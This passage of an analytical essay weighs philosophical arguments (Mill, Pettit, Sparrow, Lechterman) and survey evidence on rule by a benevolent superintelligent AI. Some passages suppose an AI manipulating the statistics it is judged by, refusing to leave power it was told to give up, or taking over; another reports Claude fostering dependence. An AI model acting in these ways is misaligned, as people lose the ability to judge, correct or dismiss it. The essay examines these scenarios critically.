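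Rost adds that even an ordinary track record is hard to assess when the ruler is far more capable than the people judging it. People judge a government by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. They would not see an epidemic that an AI prevented, and if it reorganised the whole economy, no similar economy would remain for comparison. The AI could also predict which statistics people would judge it by, and manipulate them. A benevolent AI would not do this, but people would see the same good statistics if it did. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) concludes that people would defer to such a ruler blindly, since nobody would be qualified to resist a judgement that everyone considered superintelligent.

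People could reduce this problem by keeping some regions or services under human control and comparing the results. They could also test the AI on questions whose answers they would learn later without its help. Such comparisons would work best before the AI had changed much of the world. They would also require the AI to leave some people under worse government than it could provide, which a benevolent ruler might be reluctant to do.

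### Democracy when an AI would govern better

Epistocracy is rule by whoever is most likely to decide correctly. Human versions face obvious objections, such as that an educated elite might look after its own class, but an AI belongs to no class. Donahue (2025) argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that the most popular objections do not apply to rule by an AI that decides better than any humans, individually or collectively.

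Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, reaches a similar result by considering what democracy is for. He describes several ways to automate politics. An AI could stand for election against human candidates. Each citizen could have a personal bot that represented her views and negotiated laws with everyone else's bots, as the physicist César Hidalgo has proposed. Or a computer could work out what people want from their purchases, travel and internet use. Lechterman objects that this last system would treat late-night scrolling and impulse buying as evidence of what people value. He also objects that both this system and Hidalgo's leave out public debate, which helps people discover what they think.

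Lechterman's most radical case, the "algocrat", comes closest to the benevolent AI ruler. It would read everything humans have recorded and govern by its own judgement of justice and the common good, consulting people's preferences only where it thought them relevant. Lechterman thinks anyone who values democracy only for its results would be morally obliged to install an algocrat that reliably produced better ones. Other philosophers value democracy because it gives nobody a higher rank than anybody else. But the algocrat would not live among people as a member of a ruling class, so it might not create the kind of hierarchy they object to.

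The remaining problem, according to Lechterman, is that people under AI rule could no longer see the laws as their own work and might feel like strangers in a society that suited them very well. He is unsure how much this matters, and many people might accept it in return for much less injustice. Existing democracies do not fully avoid the problem either, since a voter on the losing side among thirty million others may not feel that she made the law. But she had a say in it, and she can try to persuade the others before the next vote.

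Donahue's own objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people enough opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. He means a people as a whole, not its individual members. Suppose one country abolishes slavery after decades of campaigning, while an AI abolishes it overnight in another. Both end up with the same law, but only the first country has done something it can be proud of.

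If the campaign in this example took thirty years and the AI would have acted at once, enslaved people spent those years in slavery so that their country could free them itself. They could reasonably object to being kept enslaved for the sake of its moral record. Donahue's objection is more persuasive when delay does no one serious harm, such as in deciding how to commemorate a war or how much to spend on exploring space. For grave injustices, it can be at most one consideration among others.

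An AI may also be acceptable as a backstop that vetoes unjust laws. Like the woman in Persson and Savulescu's argument, whose brain device never had to switch on, citizens who pass a just law after an honest debate seem to deserve full credit even if the AI would have vetoed an unjust one. They would achieve less if they came to rely on the veto and stopped thinking carefully, but an AI that only blocked serious wrongs would leave them far more to achieve than one that wrote every law.

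However, this objection gives the sailor little protection. A democratic majority could ban solo crossings and still have an admirable collective record. Donahue's reason for people to govern themselves together is not also a reason to let each of them run her own life.

### Government that people cannot follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" for government that relies on computer algorithms to organise information and structure decisions. He expressly sets aside the possibility of an AI seizing power. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in public decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder.

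Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space. Books may sit beside kitchen equipment, so workers can find things only by following the route the software gives them. They know the purpose is efficiency, but they could not run the warehouse without the software. He fears that public institutions could gradually become like this, because each new system would seem a sensible improvement.

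He thinks people need more than a rough idea of what a system does. If a program selects taxpayers for investigation, people should be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, not just know that it finds likely tax evaders, though they need not follow every calculation. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk warns that even publishing how a system works can leave citizens dependent on experts to interpret it, and calls for explanations designed to help the public scrutinise those in power.

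Danaher nonetheless doubts that people should simply resist algocracy. The tax program might raise money for public services, and a carefully designed system might be less biased than human officials. He weighs the value of understanding against these benefits. Opacity is therefore a weak objection to the benevolent AI ruler, whose benefits would be enormous.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, questions the argument from opacity. On Volkov's account, opaque government is illegitimate only because it leads to violations of people's rights or of their rulers' duties to them. Algorithms do not seem to be bound by such rights and duties in the relevant sense, so the standards people apply to human rulers have less force against them. Volkov concludes that opponents of algocracy need new grounds for rejecting it, not that algocracy is legitimate.

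The reply works better for a tax program than for the assumed AI. The program cannot owe a taxpayer an explanation, but the government that uses it can, and delegating the decision to the program does not remove that duty. An AI ruler that understood people's interests and acted on reasons would resemble an official much more than the program does. If it could recognise that it had locked someone up by mistake, it would presumably owe that person an explanation.

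Rost separates two problems that arguments about opacity tend to combine. People may be unable to see an AI's reasoning because they lack tools that better research could provide, or they may see all of it and still be unable to follow it. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read, but a determined reader can follow it because she and the judge think in broadly the same way. Rost expects that people could not follow a superintelligent ruler's reasoning at all, since its advantage would come from thinking in ways that they cannot.

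To see what this would do to government, Rost considers an AI with limited powers. It has a defined task, such as checking compliance with treaties, and human institutions can override it and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. Even this AI fails four of six tests for reasons that arise from the gap in ability:

- It cannot justify its decisions in terms that citizens can assess.
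- It has a power over people that they cannot effectively control, which republican philosophers call domination.
- Its powers tend to spread beyond their original limits.
- Relying on one system creates a single point of failure.

Rost thinks better institutions might fix the last two, for example by using several AIs to check one another, but the first two require new political theory. The other tests, whether people can hold the AI to account and whether they can correct it, depend more on technical progress.

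Under a superintelligent ruler, these safeguards also tend to fail together, because each one weakens if people can't tell whether it has governed well. With a central bank, one check can make up for weakness in another. A bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a legislature, which can see whether inflation is under control and replace the bank's head.

Rost acknowledges that the result may seem built in, since the tests come from democratic theory and the AI by definition exceeds human understanding. Rost replies that the tests give varied results for human institutions, so they are not designed to fail everything. That shows the tests are useful, but someone who cares only about good outcomes could still ask why the AI should have to pass them. Several of the tests guard against bad government, and the hypothetical AI is assumed never to govern badly. These tests matter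 more for any real AI, because its subjects could not take its benevolence for granted.

Rost suggests confining an AI's authority to areas where people can assess the results, which fits well with Raz's conditions. The AI might direct ships through a crowded channel, since everyone can count collisions and few captains care about choosing their own lane. Keeping its authority within such areas would be harder. Rost expects legislatures to give the AI more powers voluntarily after seeing how well it used the first, and a crisis could speed this up. A town pleased with how the AI ran its shipping lanes might next let it decide which boats are seaworthy, and later which sailors are fit to work.

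## AI rule that people consent to, or that never interferes

Dworkin's definition makes lack of consent a condition of paternalism, so an AI might not be acting paternalistically when it stops people who have given it permission. For example, a town that votes to let an AI inspect its boats may seem to have agreed to whatever the AI then forbids. An AI that could stop people but never did would not be acting paternalistically either, because it would not be interfering with anyone. Liberals who object to these two kinds of rule may need an objection other than paternalism.

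### Asking an AI to hold someone to a plan

Suppose the sailor knows that she gets impatient in port. She asks the AI to lock her boat whenever the forecast risk is above 10%, and to unlock it only 24 hours after she asks. A week later the risk is 12%, she wants to leave at once, and the AI makes her wait. It acts for her good and against her present wishes, but it does not replace her judgement with its own, because she chose both the limit and the delay. In a similar example from Dworkin, a man who knows he gives in to temptation asks a friend to refuse his later requests. The friend may ignore the man's change of mind, because that is what the man wanted to guard against.

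*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) describes an example from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to wait at least 24 hours after he asks before returning it. She restricts him, but on his terms. If she kept the key for his own good on terms he had not set, she would be in charge of his drinking.

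The delay gives a craving time to pass without trapping someone who has really changed his mind. If the sailor still wants to go after 24 hours, the AI must unlock the boat, even at 12%.

Approval after the event is not consent. Dworkin calls parental paternalism a wager that the child will later see that the parents were right. An AI would have an unfair advantage in such a wager, because it could influence what people later thought. Dworkin also suggests that rational people who knew their own weaknesses would take out "social insurance policies" by accepting a government that could protect them from themselves in limited ways. He admits that this is more or less a blank cheque, and so needs carefully defined limits. Such hypothetical agreement may help to justify paternalism, but it is still paternalism if people have not actually agreed.

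### Mill's slavery contract

It is harder to say what consent permits when a person cannot take it back. In chapter V of *On Liberty*, Mill considered a man who sells himself into slavery. Most "civilised" countries treated such a contract as void, and Mill agreed. Normally, he argued, others should respect a man's choice because it is evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least bearable. But a man who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act. His remaining a slave is then no evidence that slavery suits him, since he cannot leave. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that he be "free not to be free".

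Dworkin reads this as Mill's one exception to his ban on paternalism. He points out that the man's original choice was free, so by Mill's own reasoning the man may have judged his interests correctly. Dworkin thinks the real reason to void the contract is to preserve the man's ability to make later choices. This suggests that paternalism is justified only when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person, and an AI could use that principle to defend keeping the sailor ashore. Arneson replies that having more choices later is different from autonomy, which includes the right to make this choice and take responsibility for it.

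Other readings make the ban less paternalistic. Pérez Salazar (2021), in *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism*, describes the philosopher C. L. Ten's view that a slavery contract is objectionable because it is irrevocable. If the slave could recover his liberty at set intervals, the contract would resemble others that limit freedom. Ten would let a man serve a master for life if he kept wanting to, but would not let the law recognise a contract for perpetual slavery. Refusing to help a master recapture a runaway interferes with the slave much less than forbidding him to serve.

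Pérez Salazar adds that in *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill gave the "general policy of the state" as a reason for not enforcing some contracts, a reason that need not concern the slave's own good. Mill also had worries about servitude besides its irrevocability. In 1871 he wanted to make it a crime to bring Chinese workers to the United States under contracts that bound them to particular employers, even though such contracts usually ran for a fixed term.

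The political theorist Frank Lovett, in *Mill on Consensual Domination*, thinks Mill was trying to avoid paternalism by showing that people who sell themselves into slavery give up the liberty that was the reason to respect their choice. Lovett argues that this argument fails if liberty only means that nobody interferes. A kind master might hardly interfere with his slave, and people also give up freedom permanently in ordinary ways, such as by having children. Someone could take on a family, a mortgage and a demanding job to pay for them, and end up with no more freedom from interference than a slave, even though each step was reasonable.

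People could gradually hand control of their lives to an AI, starting with their savings and diet and going on to their work and travel, without ever signing anything like a slavery contract. Mill would have hated to see officials vet every step, but there would be much less need for vetting if each step stayed reversible.

In *Voluntary Slavery*, Frederick (2014) would enforce fixed-term slavery contracts, because some people might find fulfilment in serving someone else. He rules out lifelong contracts because people can be wrong about what will fulfil them. The assumed AI could weaken that reason by correctly forecasting that a particular woman would never regret signing. But if she will never want to leave, she loses nothing by keeping the right to do so. The right to leave could harm a weak-willed person Frederick describes, who would quit whenever service became hard and so lose the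 life that suited her best. A long notice period would help her for the same reason that a 24-hour delay helps the sailor.

### Handing over government for good

Mill's argument also applies to a people that gives an AI permanent power to govern. Voters' decision not to take the power back is some evidence that the AI's rule suits them, but only while they are able to take it back. A legal right to dismiss the AI would not be enough to make them able, because somebody would still have to know how to govern without it, and the AI would have to leave when told. An AI that cared only about people's good might refuse to leave if it expected them to govern themselves badly. Its power is therefore revocable only if it treats their decision as final even when the decision is a mistake.

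A majority vote is also different from each person's consent. If 60% of adults vote for AI rule, the other 40% have not agreed to it, and the AI acts paternalistically when it overrides one of them for her own good. Mill warned that democratic "self-government" means the government of each person by all the rest, not by himself. The philosopher Robert Nozick makes this point in his "Tale of the Slave" (discussed in Feser 2011). He starts with a slave under a brutal master and changes the slave's situation step by step until the slave is one of thousands who vote on what everyone must do. Nozick then asks which step ended the slavery, and apparently thinks none did.

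Most people would not accept that conclusion about democracy, since a vote is a fair way to settle matters that a society has to decide jointly. But under the harm principle, the majority has no authority to forbid the sailor's crossing, so it cannot pass that authority on to an AI.

Even if every adult voted for permanent AI rule, the share of adults who had consented to it would shrink over time. Suppose everyone lives to 80 and ages are evenly spread. After 31 years, half of all adults will be people who were under 18 or not yet born at the time of the vote. After 62 years, none of the original voters will be alive. Mill thought that a person should not be free to do as he likes "in acting for another" on the pretext that the other's affairs are his own. He was thinking mainly of parents, but the principle also applies to a generation that commits its grandchildren to AI rule.

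An AI that ruled all of humanity permanently would leave people no other government to choose. People alive today were never asked about most of their constitutions, but they can usually amend a constitution or try to emigrate.

A more serious objection is that refusing AI rule also makes a decision for later generations, who would inherit wars and diseases that the AI could have prevented. Revocable rule answers much of this objection, because later generations would have both the AI's help and the power to end its rule. But revocable rule would not be enough if the benefits depended on permanence, for instance if the AI could keep the peace only because no faction could switch it off. That might justify giving the AI permanent power to prevent attacks, but not to decide who may cross an ocean.

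### Power that the AI never uses

Now suppose the AI could take control of anything but has never stopped anyone. The sailor leaves port and the AI does nothing. Anti-paternalists have no act to object to, but Pettit would still say she is not free, because the AI could have stopped her.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, holds that one agent dominates another in a choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. Interference includes removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her say what she likes at election time, so that she speaks only by the employer's permission. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit described a Roman image of a slave whose master is so kind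 and gullible that the slave can do almost anything he wants. The Romans still regarded this slave as unfree because he had a master.

Pettit wants people to be secure enough in important choices, such as where to live and whom to associate with, that they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Because this standard does not require perfect safety, social disapproval may restrain a rich neighbour enough to meet it, but would probably not restrain a superintelligence. Pettit also thinks that people can be dominated without knowing it, so Tegmark's "Protector God" would dominate even the people who doubted that it existed.

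### Sparrow's argument that a friendly AI would still be a master

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence. He starts with a remark that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky made in 1970, that if people are lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligence hope to make it friendly. Sparrow argues that this would not make people free:

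1. One agent dominates another if it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in some of the other's choices.
2. A superintelligent AI could defeat human attempts to limit its power, as most people who worry about friendly AI already believe.
3. Only the AI's own wishes would then stop it from interfering.
4. People could therefore do as they liked only while the AI let them, like pets whose kind owner gives them the run of the house.

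The natural reply is that a benevolent AI's power would not be arbitrary, because the AI would use it only in people's interests. Sparrow answers that power can serve people's interests and still be incompatible with their freedom if they cannot resist it. He says power must be "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers must justify what they do in terms citizens accept, and that citizens who are not convinced must be able to stop them, if necessary by overthrowing them. An AI that asked people what they wanted and carried out their decisions could meet the first requirement, but it would fail the second if it could ignore them whenever it chose.

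This complaint is about people's standing in relation to the AI, while anti-paternalism is about what the AI does to them and why. Either objection can apply without the other.

| | People control the AI's power | People cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI restrains the sailor for her own good | It delays her on terms she set: neither complaint applies | It disables her boat: both complaints apply |
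| The AI leaves her alone | It gives advice when asked: neither complaint applies | It could stop her but never does: only domination applies |

An AI could meet the objection to paternalism by deciding never again to override anyone for their own good, but it would still dominate people for as long as it had uncontrolled power over them, even if it held that power only to prevent wars.

Consent may not remove domination either. Lovett points out that in *The Subjection of Women*, Mill condemned husbands' legal power over their wives even though many women agreed to marry. Because women had so few other ways to live, marriage could be a woman's best choice and still put her under a master. Mill's answer was to give women better alternatives, not to forbid them to marry. Similarly, people who accepted AI rule because the alternative was war might be choosing sensibly, but their agreement would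 not show that they were in a good position.

### An AI that cannot want to interfere

Some researchers hope to guarantee that an AI will never turn against people. Sparrow thinks that an AI that merely never wanted to harm people would not leave them free, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. He accepts that freedom might survive if the AI were designed so that it could never want to act against humanity's interests. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and wonders whether a system limited in this way would count as a real agent. Making its motives unchangeable would also be dangerous if its idea of people's interests differed from their own.

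Pettit's theory leaves some room for an AI that is unable to interfere. Simpson notes that Pettit once allowed an internal check on someone's will to count if it was disabling, as a phobia is. An AI that could not form the intention to interfere would be more like a dam above a village than a master, because the dam could kill everyone there if it burst, but nobody needs to stay on good terms with it. But anyone who could remove the AI's limit would still have power over everyone else, so its engineers might become the masters.

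The limit would also have to rule out interference for people's own good, because an AI that could not want to harm the sailor might still want to save her from drowning.

### Whether other people already dominate everyone

Simpson argues that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet, even without AI. He imagines a slave with three benevolent masters, none strong enough to interfere alone, though any two could together. The slave still depends on their goodwill, so by Pettit's reasoning they seem to dominate him. But everyone in a society depends on other people in this way, since enough of them could always join forces. Simpson concludes that freedom must rest partly on people's virtue, which Pettit's theory does not allow.

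Pettit could reply that domination requires a single agent that can interfere at will, and that a crowd that has not agreed on anything is not a single agent. If this reply works, it shows that ordinary society does not dominate its members, but it does not clear the AI, which needs nobody's cooperation to interfere. If it fails, Sparrow has to explain why depending on an AI's goodwill is worse than depending on the goodwill of one's neighbours.

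With real systems, having several masters reduces the risk. If each of the three masters independently has a 1% chance of turning hostile this year, the chance that at least two do is about 0.03%, while a slave with one master faces a 1% chance. But the assumed AI is certain to stay benevolent, so by this measure it is safer than any neighbour. Sparrow's complaint against it must therefore be that a single will is in charge, however reliable that will is.

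### How much freedom from domination is worth

Sparrow accepts that people might have good reason to become an AI's pets, but only if the benefits were spectacular. A benevolent superintelligence might well provide such benefits. He warns that people would flatter the AI and worry about displeasing it, but people who knew it was benevolent would have little reason to do either. They would still have a master, but it is doubtful that this is bad enough to justify leaving millions to die of diseases the AI could cure.

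In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three losses that people could suffer under AI rule. He defines domination as illegitimate power over people, so a basketball coach whose players have agreed to follow her does not dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good lives, and disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. Bales assumes AI systems that seek power and do not care about human flourishing, but even then he considers the arguments for expecting radical disempowerment speculative.

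A benevolent AI could dominate people without incapacitating them. When one agent gains illegitimate power over another, the other necessarily loses by it, but an agent can become more able to get things done without making others less able. Bales gives the example of a researcher who cures cancer and becomes richer, while other people also become able to do more. Under a benevolent AI, the sailor might have better health, more money and a safer boat than she could have had otherwise.

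Whether people are disenfranchised depends on what the AI does with its power. If it never interfered, people would still shape their own civilisation, though only while it let them. Bales also imagines humans running a flourishing Earth while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. The humans might live very well but have no say in most of what happened next.

Sparrow's case is strongest when people could get most of the benefits without giving up control. Suppose an AI that people can switch off would prevent 90 of every 100 early deaths that an uncontrollable one would prevent. Only the other ten would then count in favor of giving up control. Across a whole population, that is still a great many deaths, and some people would accept a master to prevent them. Choosing the controllable AI first would let them change their minds later, which they couldn't do after choosing the uncontrollable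 one.

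## What the public thinks of letting AI decide

Some people might accept an AI they could not switch off if it prevented enough early deaths, but pollsters have mostly asked about smaller steps. Surveys generally find that many people want AI to inform and assist them, but far fewer want it to decide for them. Results differ most on politics, where one survey found that a majority of Europeans would give some parliamentary seats to an algorithm, while others found strong opposition.

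### Advice and help

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,023 US adults how much they would let AI assist with their day-to-day tasks and activities. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13% said a lot, 60% a little and 27% not at all. Many of those who would accept help still felt uneasy about it. Of all respondents, 61% wanted more control over how their lives involve AI, and only 17% were comfortable with the control they had.

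The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI for governments and developers, runs international online surveys called Global Dialogues. In the ninth round, 1,103 people from 69 countries answered questions about decisions in their communities. About 77% said they would be more likely to take part in such a decision if an AI sent them a personal report on how the decision would affect their household. When offered several ways of making these decisions, 49.7% preferred to decide for themselves with an AI explaining the issues, while 3.7% chose an AI that decides on their behalf.

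Only 8.4% wanted a human to decide on their behalf, so the participants seem to have disliked having anyone, human or AI, decide for them. More of them wanted help from AI than from humans. For decisions about spending local taxes, 47.8% wanted help from AI and 28.0% from humans.

These participants are not typical of the world's population. The project recruits them through Prolific, an online panel, and two-thirds were under 35. They are probably more open to AI than most people, which makes the 3.7% more striking.

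Some people would delegate tasks to an AI as well as get help from it. In the same round, 30.6% were comfortable with an AI generating their arguments, 26.6% with an AI representing those arguments, and 9.5% with an AI attending a meeting in their place. A third would rather have an AI apply existing rules quickly than attend a longer meeting in person.

People are less keen on AI that helps politicians. In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) surveyed 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan in November 2024. Respondents rated their support, from 1 (do not support at all) to 5 (support completely), for AI that helped members of parliament to decide better and for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians".

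| Average support, from 1 to 5 | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps members of parliament decide | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots decide for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

All four averages are below the midpoint of 3. Almost half of the British respondents gave the lowest rating to AI that helps politicians, and nearly four in five gave it to AI that replaces politicians' decisions. Those with a university degree were more favourable than others to AI that helps and less favourable to AI that replaces decisions, which suggests that they saw a difference between the two.

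### Personal decisions

Pew also asked Americans whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role at all in ten areas. The table gives the answers for eight of those areas. Most of the remaining respondents were not sure.

| Area | Big role | Small role | No role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 35% | 39% | 12% |
| Developing new medicines | 31% | 35% | 18% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23% | 38% | 22% |
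| Giving people mental health support | 11% | 34% | 36% |
| Choosing who serves on a jury | 5% | 28% | 47% |
| Deciding how to govern the country | 4% | 23% | 60% |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 3% | 16% | 66% |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 3% | 8% | 73% |

Opposition to paternalism cannot explain all of these results. Someone who gets advice about God from an AI is free to ignore it, and the harm principle permits advice, yet more people rejected this role than any other. They may think that a machine cannot understand faith, that nobody can forecast love, or that such questions are too private for outside help. The survey does not separate these reasons. It also asked what role AI should play in society, not what respondents would do themselves, and someone who would never discuss her faith with a chatbot might be happy for her neighbour to do so.

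In 2018 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies in which people disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. They disliked it even when the decisions turned out well, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. They were more accepting of machines that only gave advice. These studies predate modern chatbots, and the belief that machines cannot fully think or feel may be weakening. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 36.3% of participants had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious.

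People seem more willing to accept a machine's decision when the alternative is an official's. IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* reports that in 2021 a third of Europeans would have preferred an algorithm to a civil servant for deciding their welfare payments or approving a visa to work abroad. A visa applicant doesn't make that decision in either case, so she gives up no control by preferring the algorithm, whereas the sailor would be giving up a decision that is now hers.

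Economists have measured how much people will pay to make a decision themselves. In a 2014 experiment by David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler, participants could bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Given what they believed about their chances, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money, but they did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

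This gives a rough estimate of *c*, the value a person loses in the earlier model when a decision is taken away from her. That model set *c* at 10 and valued the AI's decision at 99 before subtracting *c*. Someone who would give up 8% to 15% of 99 to decide for herself has a *c* of about 8 to 15, so 10 was a reasonable guess for a decision like these bets. But the stakes were small and the partner was human. Most people care less about a quiz question than the sailor does about her crossing, so she might give up far more than 15% to keep the decision.

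Many Americans also share Mill's worry that people lose abilities they don't use. In the Pew survey, 40% expected AI to make people worse at making difficult decisions, and 19% expected it to make them better. About half were extremely or very concerned that people would become less able to do things on their own. Among those who rated AI's risks to society as high, the most common reason they gave was the loss of human abilities and connections.

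### What people hand over to chatbots

What people do with AI may differ from what they tell pollsters. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Language models graded the conversations, so that researchers did not have to read private messages. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone:

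- It could give her a distorted picture of reality, for instance by confirming that strangers were conspiring against her.
- It could replace her value judgements, as when a user keeps asking whether she is a good person.
- It could take over actions that ought to express her values, such as ending a relationship.

Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common in conversations about personal matters. They appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software.

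Some users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner loved them. Claude sometimes called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. Other users had it write their romantic messages, with instructions about when to send them. A few users relied on it for almost every decision, including whether to shower or eat first.

These findings are consistent with two-thirds of Americans seeing no role for AI in judging love. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, not people, so a few heavy users could account for many of the cases. The study also measured mainly the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows a person's values. Clear signs that users had acted against their own values, such as regretting a message Claude had drafted, appeared in only 0.018% of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret such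 a message may never return to say so.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were rated positively more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that what pleases users in the short term may conflict with their longer-term interests, but acknowledge that people may have a robust desire to defer. The share of rated conversations with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not establish. If people tend to approve of an AI that takes over their judgements, approval ratings are a poor way for a benevolent AI to tell whether it has taken over too much.

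The people in this study asked Claude what to do and could ignore its answer. The same was true in the UK AI Security Institute's trial, although most participants who discussed a personal problem said they followed the AI's advice. Someone who asks an AI to write a message ending her relationship has not agreed to let it send the message if she changes her mind. So heavy reliance on chatbots is evidence that some people like to delegate, but not that they would accept being overridden.

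### Replacing politicians

IE University in Spain surveyed people in eight European countries in 2019 and found that one in four would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country.

Its 2021 survey, of 2,769 people in 11 countries, attracted much more attention. According to Pérez-Ortiz, in *Will AI replace policymakers?*, it asked whether people would cut the number of members of parliament and give those seats to an algorithm that had access to their data and would use it to maximise their interests. The idea appealed to 51% of Europeans, over 75% of people in China, about 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. Among Europeans aged 25 to 34, support was above 60%, according to The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI*.

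Although a majority of Europeans supported replacing some MPs with AI, Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that 69% of people in Britain, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany opposed the idea. The British figures for and against add up to 100%, so the survey either didn't let people say they were unsure or left those people out of the results. The headline figures from 2019 and 2021 don't show that support doubled, because the 2019 survey asked about letting AI make the important decisions, which is a bigger step than giving it some of the seats, and the 2021 survey covered more countries.

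Experiments can show more clearly what people object to, because researchers change one feature of the arrangement and keep the rest the same. In a 2020 experiment with 572 people, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich compared three ways of making decisions in the European Union: politicians alone, AI alone, or both together. Participants thought the existing system of politicians alone gave citizens the most say, but they rated the process and results of joint decisions about as highly. They tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

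Pickering and colleagues describe a 2023 British study in which Horvath and others asked people to choose between versions of a public service that used AI. Support rose when the system was accurate and transparent and people could easily appeal against its decisions. It fell when private companies were involved. The benevolent AI ruler would give people the accuracy they want, but if nobody could overrule it, they could appeal only by asking it to reconsider.

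### AI as a government

In the United States, handing government over to AI is less popular than handing over most other tasks, and 60% of Pew's respondents wanted AI to play no part in deciding how to govern the country. Global Dialogues participants were more positive when asked to compare AI with their politicians. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that nearly 38% of the fourth round's 1,052 participants, from 68 countries, thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. In the ninth round, the figure was 36.6%.

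*Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025, says that a much higher share, 58%, thought AI could make better decisions than their local elected representatives. The project's index for the same year gives 58% as the share who trust chatbots more than elected representatives. The review has probably attached the number to the wrong question, since the share who thought AI could make better decisions is given as 37% or 38% in several other places.

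The ninth round came closest to the case of the benevolent AI ruler, because it asked people to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even on that assumption, 70.6% said AI should never set a criminal sentence and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under. One explanation, supported across every demographic group, was that humans should make these decisions because they are the ones affected. Mill similarly argued that decisions should rest with the people who must live with the results. Some participants may not have really accepted that the AI would be more accurate, but the result suggests that doubts about its competence are not the only objection.

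The same round suggests that most people, like Estlund, distinguish between judging better and having the right to decide. Of every 1,000 participants, about 366 thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives, but only 37 wanted it to make community decisions for them. If the same people answered both questions, at least nine in ten of those who thought AI could decide better did not want it to decide for them.

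In the 2025 Global Dialogues, 28% agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome. This is the answer most favourable to an AI ruler, but people tend to agree with survey statements, so the figure might have been lower if participants had chosen between several arrangements. The statement also leaves open whose outcome would be better. Someone could want an AI to overrule a corrupt ministry and still object if it overruled her own decision to go sailing.

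People who work on AI and democracy may be more sceptical. At a Cooperative AI Foundation workshop, 57 participants voted on 33 statements. According to the foundation's *Supercooperation*, the statement they rejected most was a prediction that by 2036 people would be better off handing decisions to AI agents because people don't know what they want. The case for a benevolent AI ruler depends on this claim. The participants were a small group at one event, so their votes cannot be taken as the view of the whole field.

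### Trust in AI and in the companies behind it

People can trust an AI system without trusting its makers. In the 2025 Global Dialogues, 55% of participants trusted AI chatbots and about 34% trusted AI companies. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, participants trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots. The gap between chatbots and companies appeared in three rounds of about 1,000 people each, but part of it may come from the wording, because the survey asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests and whether companies do what is right. A person could think that a company's product serves her well but that the company treats its workers or competitors badly.

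Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys on both sides of the Atlantic that found the public wary of AI and distrustful of the executives promoting it.

In September 2026, two surveys of 37 countries each seemed to reach opposite conclusions. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the countries Gallup surveyed, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that Pew found pessimism about jobs and inequality. Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people between February and June. In the median country, 37% were more concerned than excited about AI and 41% were equally concerned and excited, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026).

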